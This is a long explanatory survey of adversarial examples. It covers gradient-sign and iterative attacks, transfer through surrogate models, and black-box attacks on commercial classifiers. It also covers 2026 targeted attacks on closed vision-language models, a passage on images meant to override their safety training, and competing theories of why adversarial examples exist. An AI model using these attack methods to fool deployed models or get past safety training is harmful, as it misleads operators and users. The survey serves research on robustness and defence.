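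The gradient sign method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes that turns its score into a probability. The loss always rises as the score moves toward the wrong class, so the perturbation that moves the score farthest also raises the loss the most. This perturbation is the same for every image of a class and reversed for the other class. With ten classes, the best perturbation depends on which wrong class is easiest to reach, and the sign of the gradient may not give that perturbation even if every score is linear. In a deep network, the gradient also describes the loss only near the original image, so the method is approximate for both reasons.

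### What a single step does

The paper's best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet classified it as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after one step with ε = 0.007, as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, gives these figures alongside the picture. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, confirms that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version, so saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would restore the original. The example is a single photograph, and the paper gives no error rate for ImageNet.

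The measurements come from smaller images. CIFAR-10, in the last row, is a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error after one step | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
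| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. Its perturbation is just the signs of its weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person would not readily connect the pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7. The budget of 0.25 is the visible 64-level speckle discussed earlier. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 does not convert as simply to grey levels, because the team had preprocessed the photographs. It is about a fifth of the typical spread of the preprocessed values.

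The RBF network, included as a contrast, is confident only near patterns it has stored, so its score can't keep rising along a straight line. As the linear explanation predicts, it was almost never confident when fooled, whereas its confidence on clean digits averaged 60.6%. It was still wrong more than half the time. The attack is a straight step designed for linear models, so this test shows little about how RBF networks would handle an attack designed for them. The PDF detectors of 2013 had looked safe for much the same reason.

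Random noise turned out to be poor training as well as a poor attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with a random +0.25 or −0.25 added to each pixel, the gradient sign method still fooled it 86.2% of the time. (Training on adversarial examples works better.)

The team also checked linearity more directly by adding the sign pattern to one digit, a 4, in steadily changing amounts. The ten raw scores followed a few nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels held over long ranges of ε. This is evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' guess that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets, though the test covered only one digit and one sign pattern. Networks may not even need training to have adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single gradient step finds them, with high probability,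 in fully connected networks with random weights.

In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted" but proposed a different one.

### Taking more than one step

How well a single step works depends on how far the loss stays close to linear as the image changes. It seems to stay close enough when each pixel changes by at most 0.5% of its range, a little over one grey level. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, for changes this small, the average size of a network's input gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, even to attacks that take many steps.

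The linear explanation fits larger perturbations less well. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran the gradient sign method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. Changes of 2 grey levels cut its accuracy by half, but increasing them to 32 levels reduced it hardly any further. If the model were linear, changes 16 times as large would shift its scores 16 times as far. The gradient signs are computed at the original image and probably stop being correct well before the changes reach 32 levels.

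The remedy is to take short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. In the *basic iterative method*, Kurakin and colleagues move every value by one grey level according to the current signs, then clip any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the range from 0 to 255. With a budget of 16 levels, they take 20 steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a form of *projected gradient descent* that is the same loop, usually started from a random point within the budget. Both methods closely resemble the 2013 descent of Biggio and colleagues, but they follow the signs of the gradient instead of the gradient itself. For an L-infinity budget, bringing a point back within the limit means clipping each value separately. Against logistic regression, the extra steps gain nothing because the signs never change,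 so the loop ends at the same point as the single step.

Against Inception v3, the basic iterative method caused more misclassifications than the single-step method at budgets below 48 levels. Kurakin and colleagues also tried a targeted version, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. The targeted version aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and it caused the network to misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

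The choice of attack matters most in measuring how robust a network is. Mądry and colleagues tested networks they had trained to resist attack. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, their network classified 95.6% of digits correctly against a single-step attack, but 89.3% against an attack with 100 steps and 20 starting points. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, accuracy was 56.1% after one step and 45.8% after 20. They also ran the multi-step attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. They therefore conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than projected gradient descent, though they accept that there could be a few perturbations with much higher loss that such attacks don't find.

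## Transfer of perturbations from one model to another

All the attacks on neural networks described so far compute a gradient, which requires the model's parameters. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its parameters secret. An attacker may still succeed, because a perturbation computed on one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues found that separately trained networks shared some of the same errors, although they thought it natural to expect the exact pattern of a minimal perturbation to be an accident of one training run.

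In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and uses it against another, the target. The two models may have different layers but learn from the same images, or they may learn from sets of images that don't overlap. An outside attacker usually knows little about the target, often only what task it performs.

### Errors that were there already

An obvious measure of transfer is the share of altered images that the target gets wrong, but it misleads if the target also gets many unaltered images wrong. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, avoid this in their definition, which counts the images x for which

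f′(x + r) ≠ f′(x),

where f′ is the target and r is the perturbation computed on the surrogate. Suppose a target misclassifies 20 of 100 unaltered images and gives all 100 the same labels after the perturbation. By this definition nothing has transferred, although the error rate is 20%. In their experiments, however, they report plain error rates, and so do Szegedy and colleagues.

Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial versions of the MNIST training digits for each of their six classifiers and tested each set on the other five. The columns of the table show each classifier's error rate. Sizes are RMS distortions, and the number after "linear" is the weight decay.

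| Digits altered to fool | Size | Linear, 0.0001 | Linear, 0.01 | Linear, 1 | 100-unit layers | 200-unit layers | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (unaltered) | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Linear, 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, 0.01 | 0.1 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, 1 | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
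| 100-unit layers | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-unit layers | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |

The linear classifier with a weight decay of 1 gets 21.2% of the unaltered digits wrong, so its error rate of more than 21% on every set overstates how easily it is fooled. Four of the five sets made for other classifiers add less than 4 points to its error rate. The two networks with hidden layers are better evidence of transfer, because they make no errors on unaltered training digits. Examples made for other classifiers fooled them between 2% and 48% of the time.

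### How much of this is size?

The two sets of examples that transferred best also had the largest distortions. The set made for the linear classifier with a weight decay of 1 had a distortion of 0.14 and produced error rates of 34–76% in the other models. No set with a distortion below 0.09 produced an error rate above 38% in another model.

The size of the perturbations also helps to explain why they can transfer much better in one direction than the other. Examples made for the linear classifier with a weight decay of 0.01 raised the error rate of the 0.0001 version to 87.1%. Examples made for the 0.0001 version gave the 0.01 classifier an error rate of only 11.7%, compared with 10% for unaltered digits. Fooling the 0.01 classifier takes an average distortion of 0.1 even when the perturbation is designed for it, but the examples made for the 0.0001 classifier have an average distortion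 of only 0.062.

But size can't be the whole explanation, because the perturbation also has to point in a direction that matters to the target. The networks with hidden layers make few errors even with random noise of 0.3, more than twice the largest distortion in the table. The perturbations made for the autoencoder are larger than those made for the network with 200-unit layers, yet they fooled the network with 100-unit layers about half as often. Measuring how much direction contributes would require holding the size fixed.

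### Networks trained on different digits

Szegedy and colleagues did this in their next experiment, which also tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. They split the 60,000 training digits in half, then trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C have two layers of 100 units each, while B has layers of 123 and 456 units. This time the team altered the test digits, which none of the networks had been trained on.

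| Digits altered to fool | Size | A (first half) | B (first half) | C (second half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (unaltered) | 0 | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, amplified | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, amplified | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, amplified | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
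| (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Minimum-distortion perturbations transferred weakly between networks trained on different halves of the data. Error rates were 5.1–8.2%, compared with about 2% for unaltered digits, so the perturbations account for roughly three to six errors per hundred digits. The paper's summary says that "a relatively large fraction" of examples carries over to networks trained on other data, which is generous for these figures.

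The team then scaled up the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, or about 26 grey levels. (They call this a 40% increase, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of two-thirds.) Transfer between networks trained on different halves of the digits rose to 22–50%, and transfer between the two networks trained on the same half was almost complete. Noise of the same size still caused fewer than 3% errors. Since all these changes have the same size, the differences in error rate must come from their direction. Networks trained on the same digits evidently share far more of the directions that cause errors than networks trained on different digits do.

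The amplified rows also suggest that minimal perturbations measure transfer poorly. Models A and B learned from the same digits, and the perturbations made against them are nearly the same size, yet A's examples fooled B four times as often as B's fooled A. After amplification, the two rates were 98% and 96%. A minimal perturbation stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, so whether it also crosses the target's depends on small differences between the two boundaries. This supports the argument of Biggio and colleagues that an attacker with only a surrogate should look for examples that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence.

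Szegedy and colleagues give no transfer rates for photographs. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues tested more kinds of model and a larger budget, also on MNIST. They divided 50,000 digits into five non-overlapping sets and trained one model of each kind on each set. With the gradient sign method and a budget of 0.3, examples transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. These rates are far above the 5–8% reported in 2013, but the perturbations are up to five times as large. Transfer between models of the same kind was weaker for support vector machines, decision trees, and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which take the label of the most similar training images.

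Adversarial examples also transferred between different kinds of model. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for a logistic regression model, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on which model the examples were made for. Perturbations made for decision trees were about a tenth as large as the others, so the error rates for those examples aren't comparable with the rest. Mixing different kinds of model offered only limited protection, since a committee of all five kinds, which chose the most common answer, still misclassified 44.14% of the examples made for logistic regression.

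### Attacking a model through a surrogate

In the PDF experiment of 2013, the attacker collected files to train the surrogate. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that doesn't need a large collection. The attacker doesn't know the target's parameters, layers or training data, and sees only the label it gives to each input. The attacker starts with a few images, such as ten of each digit, generates more inputs from them, and has the target label them all. A surrogate trained on those labels learns similar decision boundaries, and the attacker can compute its gradients.

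The team tried this on classifiers hosted by three companies. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. With logistic regression as the surrogate, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* reports that these two attacks took only 800 queries each. The companies' services had trained the target models for the team's own accounts, so the team did not attack a product in use. Any wrong label counted as a success. Still, the team had no access to the models' internals, which makes this a more realistic test than attacking one's own network as if its internals were unknown.

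Papernot and colleagues found that the surrogate did not have to resemble the target, since the number, type and size of its layers had relatively little effect. The choice of queries mattered more. When they queried the target with random noise, the surrogate failed to learn, probably because noise is so unlike real inputs. The attack also got past defences that had made adversarial examples harder to compute. A defence on the target does not change the surrogate, so if it works by flattening the target's gradient, an attacker can use the surrogate's gradient instead.

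### Which perturbations transfer

Both 2016 experiments counted any wrong answer as a success. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used larger models and a large dataset, and found that it is much harder to make a second model give one particular wrong answer. Untargeted examples that transferred were easy to find, but targeted ones made by existing methods almost never kept their target label on another model. This is unsurprising if there are hundreds of wrong labels, because two models can both be wrong without giving the same wrong label.

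Liu and colleagues had more success when they computed each perturbation on several surrogates at once. For the first time, a large proportion of targeted examples transferred with their target labels. Examples made this way also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier whose workings they did not know. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) explains that an example that fools every model in a group is more likely to fool one outside it. It also reports that the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the data and other factors, so a transfer rate is hard to interpret without those details.

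*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies two main factors in transfer, the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity, and tests them on a wide range of linear and nonlinear classifiers. The 2013 figures fit the first factor fairly well. It took more distortion to fool the autoencoder directly than to fool either network with hidden layers, and examples made for other classifiers usually fooled it less often too. The surrogate's role is harder to see in those figures because the most heavily restricted linear classifier, whose examples transferred most widely, also had the largest perturbations.

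In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) benchmarked attacks under the same limit on perturbation size, an L-infinity norm of 16 grey levels. They computed perturbations for 1,000 photographs on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on other networks, including ViT, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and has no stack of convolutional layers. The table shows error rates for four of the attacks.

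| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient sign step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| GRA, a later method | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% |

An attack that works better on a known model does not necessarily transfer better to an unknown one. A ten-step attack fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, almost every time but transferred worse than a single-step attack, presumably because the extra steps fit the perturbation to details that only the surrogate has. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, more than made up the loss, and later methods improved transfer much further.

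ViT seems very robust to the plain ten-step attack but much less robust to GRA. Wang and colleagues also found that some published methods did no better than established baselines when they tested all of them under the same conditions.

### Closed vision-language models in 2026

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. It usually has an image encoder, which turns pixels into vectors that the rest of the model uses. The encoders inside GPT, Claude and Gemini are secret, but anyone can download others, such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. In recent attacks, attackers use several public encoders as surrogates for the secret one. They alter a source photograph until its vectors in the public encoders resemble those of an unrelated target photograph, then submit the altered photograph to the closed model.

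Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five surrogate encoders and 1,000 pairs of photographs in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They allowed every pixel value to change by up to 16 grey levels, a limit at which only some attacks are easy to see. In August 2026 they tested their method and two older ones on five recent commercial models.

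| Target | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The researchers had the model under attack describe both the altered photograph and the target photograph in at most 25 words. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as a success, on the view that the descriptions then share a main subject. GPT-4o received only the descriptions, so the perturbation couldn't affect it directly. Chance matches seem to be rare, since one older attack succeeded on only 0.1% of the same pairs, averaged over six slightly earlier commercial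 models.

These are targeted attacks, the kind that almost never transferred in 2016 without a group of surrogates. The attacker sends no queries to the model while making the image. (The researchers did choose some of the method's settings by how well they worked on the six earlier models, so the five newer ones are the better test.)

The GPT-5.6 models looked far more robust than the others under the two older attacks. The gap is much smaller under the newest attack, so part of that apparent robustness came from the weakness of the older ones. There is some sign that newer versions are more robust. Jia and colleagues succeeded 69.6% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 82.2% against Claude Opus 4.8, and less often against the newer models from the same companies. However, they succeeded slightly more often against Google's newer model (81.2%) than against its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%).

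A small sample can make an attack look more successful than it is. Across the six earlier models, the attack's average success rate was 75.0% on the full 1,000 pairs but 85.5% on the 100 pairs used to choose settings and run several side experiments. On those 100 pairs, compressing the altered images as JPEG files lowered the rate only to 80.3%, and the most effective of six defences lowered it to 58.7%.

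In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested a different method on 15 models, with the same budget and nearly the same threshold. It succeeded 76.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 50.8% against Gemini 3 Flash and 44.5% against GPT-5.4. Letting these models reason before they answered changed the rates by less than 3 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the perturbation corrupts what the model sees before reasoning starts, so the model can reason only from the wrong evidence.

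Their attack also depended heavily on using several surrogates. With one CLIP encoder instead of three, its success rate fell to 23% against Claude Opus 4.6, 14% against Gemini 3 Flash and 6% against GPT-5.4.

Models with public weights were not consistently easier or harder to fool. Attack success rates ranged from 87.1% for GLM-4.6V to 28.0% for Gemma 3, and the Gemma figure may be too high. Four weak attacks that hardly ever succeeded on the other models scored 9–16% on Gemma, which suggests some of its descriptions match the target by coincidence.

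### What moves the success rate

The threshold and the budget both have a large effect, as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) show for another attack in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*. The attack sends the target model 121 queries per image to find which parts of the image affect its output. They count a similarity score of 0.3 as a success.

| Threshold and budget | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
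|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 16 grey levels | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5, 16 grey levels | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7, 16 grey levels | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.3, 8 grey levels | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 0.3, 4 grey levels | 26% | 11% | 1% |

The same altered images can thus produce a reported success rate of 70% or 11% against Claude. To check their threshold of 0.3, the researchers had three people judge 300 responses without knowing the scores. The people counted 77.7% as matching the target and the automatic judge counted 79.3%. The two agreed on 93.7% of cases, which is good support for the threshold. If the other studies' scores work the same way, their threshold of 0.5 is stricter than human judgement and their rates are, if anything, too low.

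The perturbation budget matters more than the queries for an attacker who wants the change to stay hidden. At 4 grey levels, which is closer to imperceptible, targeted transfer mostly failed on two of the three models. At 16 levels, a version of the attack that sends no queries to the target succeeded 93%, 81% and 64% of the time on the three models, so the queries added only 4 to 6 points.

These studies differ on which models are hardest to fool. All three ran an older method, M-Attack, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded about 42% of the time for both Jia and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues, but only 9% of the time for Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, who had the most lenient threshold for counting a success. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reported the higher rate, 81% compared with 30.9% for Jia and colleagues. Their lenient threshold could explain the Gemini difference but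 not the Claude one, which may be due to something in their set-up, such as their use of 100 pairs and a different group of surrogates. Three teams found with different methods that targeted perturbations now transfer to commercial models, so that result seems well established, but no ranking of the companies by robustness does.

### Images meant to override safety training

In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to make images that would override the safety training of vision-language models, so that the models complied with requests they would normally refuse. The images worked on the models used to make them but rarely transferred to others.

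This does not contradict the results of 2026, because the attacks had different goals. An attacker may be able to get a wrong description just by making an image encoder's output for one picture resemble its output for another, and encoders trained on similar pictures probably represent a dog in similar ways. Overriding a refusal requires changing how the rest of the model responds, and a public encoder such as CLIP has no safety training, so attackers cannot use it alone to practise this. The three studies of 2026 tested only descriptions, so their high success rates are not evidence that images can now override safety training in closed models or make an agent take a chosen action.

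## Competing explanations of why adversarial examples exist

Transfer is one of five facts that a good explanation of adversarial examples has to cover:

- Almost every trained classifier has adversarial examples, including linear ones.
- The changes can be much smaller than random noise that does no harm.
- On photographs, the changes look like noise and not like parts of the wrong object.
- Perturbations often transfer, even between models trained on different images.
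- Networks that learn from adversarial examples during training, a method called adversarial training, are harder to fool.

Researchers have not settled on one explanation, and several of the candidates could be true at once.

### Rare but dense pockets

Szegedy and colleagues saw a contradiction in their results, because a network that classifies new images well should not have adversarial examples close to nearly all of them. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare, so a test set almost never contains one, but also dense, "much like the rational numbers", so there is one near nearly every image.

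Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, make the analogy concrete with a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative. It is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. A number picked at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any test on randomly picked numbers. Yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number it gets right.

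So a classifier can have good accuracy and still have errors everywhere, but the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a rule. It also can't literally describe a neural network, because a network's scores change continuously. If a wrong label clearly has the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score in some small region around that point.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples exploit quirks of individual networks that averaging would remove. They trained twelve networks on MNIST from different random starts and averaged their outputs. The ensemble still misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool all twelve networks, and 87.9% of digits altered to fool only one. The alterations were large, up to 64 grey levels per pixel, but if each network's errors lay in unrelated pockets, averaging in the other eleven should have corrected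 the errors of the one under attack. This transfer of errors between networks is the main evidence against the pockets explanation.

### Linearity and its critics

Goodfellow and colleagues' own explanation, that many tiny changes add up in a nearly linear network, accounts for transfer better. They suggest that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. A perturbation in one direction should then fool all of them into giving the same wrong answer.

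They checked this with digits altered to fool a maxout network. When a linear classifier also misclassified one of these digits, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. When an RBF network, which is much less linear, also misclassified one, it chose the same wrong label 54.3% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 11% if all nine wrong digits were equally likely, and more if the classifiers favour some digits.

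Tanay and Griffin object that high dimension and linearity are not enough to explain adversarial examples. As an image gains pixels, a perturbation can shift the score further, but the image also contributes more to the score, so the perturbation's relative effect need not change. This assumes that the weights match the images, as trained weights do to some extent. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM at each size. Fooling the SVM on 99% of the digits took an RMS distortion of about 0.16 at both sizes, despite the fiftyfold increase in pixels.

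By contrast, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' neural networks became more vulnerable as the photographs got larger. Both results can be right if the increase comes from how networks are initialized and trained, because an SVM has no random starting weights that could affect its vulnerability.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. Following its gradient from an image in the black class turns the right half grey and then white, at which point the image really belongs to the other class.

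Their last objection is that Goodfellow and colleagues' argument doesn't explain why the perturbations that fool a linear classifier look so unlike those that fool GoogLeNet. A linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s has weights that look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, and fooling it takes a plainly visible change. The perturbations that fool GoogLeNet are faint and look like static.

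### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin instead start from the observation that real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images, varying a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A decision boundary can tilt toward a direction of little variation without changing the label of any real image.

Suppose images have two pixels. One class has x₁ = 0.9 and the other has x₁ = 0.1, while x₂ is always 0.5. The score x₁ − 0.5 separates them, and every example is 0.4 from the boundary. The score (x₁ − 0.5) + 10(x₂ − 0.5) gives every example the same label, because the added term is always zero. But the boundary is then only about 0.04 away, and the shortest way across it is almost entirely a change in x₂, which has nothing to do with the class.

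Real data vary at least slightly in most directions, so tilting the boundary changes some labels, but it can change very few. Tanay and Griffin consider bell-shaped data whose variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other. They calculate that tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes 0.2% of the labels. The same geometry implies that this tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical example.

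They think overfitting causes the tilt. When they replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with pure noise, an SVM that tolerated some training errors hardly tilted. An SVM forced to fit every training image tilted by 97% of a right angle from the direction joining the two class averages. The perturbations that fooled it were barely visible, fine-grained static, much like GoogLeNet's, although the classifier was linear. On MNIST, weakening regularization (the penalty against fitting the training data too closely) also produced more tilt and smaller adversarial perturbations.

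This explains the noisy look of perturbations better than earlier accounts do. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) extend it to adversarial training, which they conjecture removes the tilt. The gradient would then point along directions in which real images vary, so adversarial examples would stay closer to real images.

However, Tanay and Griffin experimented only on linear classifiers, and only suggested that deep networks suffer from a curved version of the same problem. Overfitting also doesn't easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks that overfit different training images have no obvious reason to tilt the same way. Some tilt was also useful on the 3s and 7s, where the SVM with the fewest test errors was tilted more than the most heavily regularized one, because the extra directions helped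 it tell the digits apart.

### High-dimensional geometry

Some theorists argue that small adversarial changes can always fool a classifier that makes any errors. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues studied a made-up task in which a classifier must tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions.

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. A typical point on the sphere is then within about 0.10 of an error, even though two random points are typically about 1.41 apart. This is because nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator. If the errors fill a single round cap, the cap's edge is only about 2.33/√500 from the equator, and so about that far from a typical point. No other arrangement of the errors would keep them farther from most points. Even with one error per million points, the distance is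 only about 0.21.

The argument doesn't depend on gradients, layers or training, so it would explain why adversarial examples turn up in such different models. But it doesn't locate the errors, so it doesn't explain why two classifiers share them or why the perturbations look like static.

It also depends on how the data are spread, and points drawn evenly from a sphere are not much like photographs. Shafahi and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to the cube of all possible pixel values, but their guarantee weakens as each class becomes more concentrated in a small part of the cube. A point drawn evenly from the cube looks like coloured static, while photographs are very concentrated because their neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The theorems may still hold in some form for photographs, but setting the dimension to 150,528 doesn't make the sphere calculation apply to them.

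People make some errors but seem to withstand small changes. This is not a decisive counterexample, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person. Tanay and Griffin reply "Go ahead, generate them!" to anyone worried about adversarial examples for humans.

### Useful patterns that people don't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) question whether the network is making a mistake in the usual sense. They argue that image collections contain faint patterns that predict the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker can then alter the faint patterns without changing anything a person would notice.

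They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

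A classifier can be more accurate on unperturbed inputs if it relies on a feature that small perturbations can reverse, as an example with two measurements shows. The first measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses only the first is right 84% of the time, while one that uses only the second is almost never wrong, because the classes are 20 standard deviations apart. Ordinary training therefore favours the second measurement. But an attacker who can change a measurement by 0.2 can reverse the second one completely, while the same change to the first lowers its accuracy only to 79%, so adversarial training favours the first.

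This boundary also tilts towards a direction in which the data vary little. But this tilt makes the classifier more accurate on new data, so it isn't overfitting.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick another class, say "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
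3. Label the perturbed image "cat", though it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new network on nothing else.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the original network, the new network should learn nothing useful about real cats. In one version of the experiment, the team picked the new class at random for each image. In the other, they always replaced a given class with the same wrong one, so every dog, for example, became a "cat".

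| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative because everything a person can see in that training set points to the wrong answer. A network that learned from the visible shapes would call every dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero, while random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps it classify unaltered photographs.

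The reverse experiment removed non-robust features. To make each image, the team started from a random, unrelated one and changed it until it produced much the same response in an adversarially trained network as a chosen training image did. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images was accurate on the normal test set and also resisted attacks to a significant degree. When the team used an ordinary network to make the images, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

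This counts against several of the other explanations. The robust network had the usual nearly linear parts and ordinary training, so neither is enough by itself to make a network fragile. Geometry can't explain the usual level of fragility either, since the test images were the same as before.

If different networks learn the same useful patterns, adversarial examples should transfer between them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-label images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

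### The published replies

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical but independently reproduced the relabelling experiment, and nobody reported a failed replication.

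Goh tested another possible explanation for the experiment's results. Perturbing an image towards "cat" could very slightly strengthen its visible cat-like features, and a network trained on random labels could learn from that. He found that this contributes a little to the random-label result, but saw no sign of it in the fixed-label one, where the visible features strongly favour the wrong class.

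Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that do not transfer, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about normal images. He also made an artificial task with no non-robust features, and networks still became vulnerable when they overfitted to training data that contained wrong labels. So some adversarial examples are bugs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied for the original team that they had never meant to deny this. They had claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough.

 

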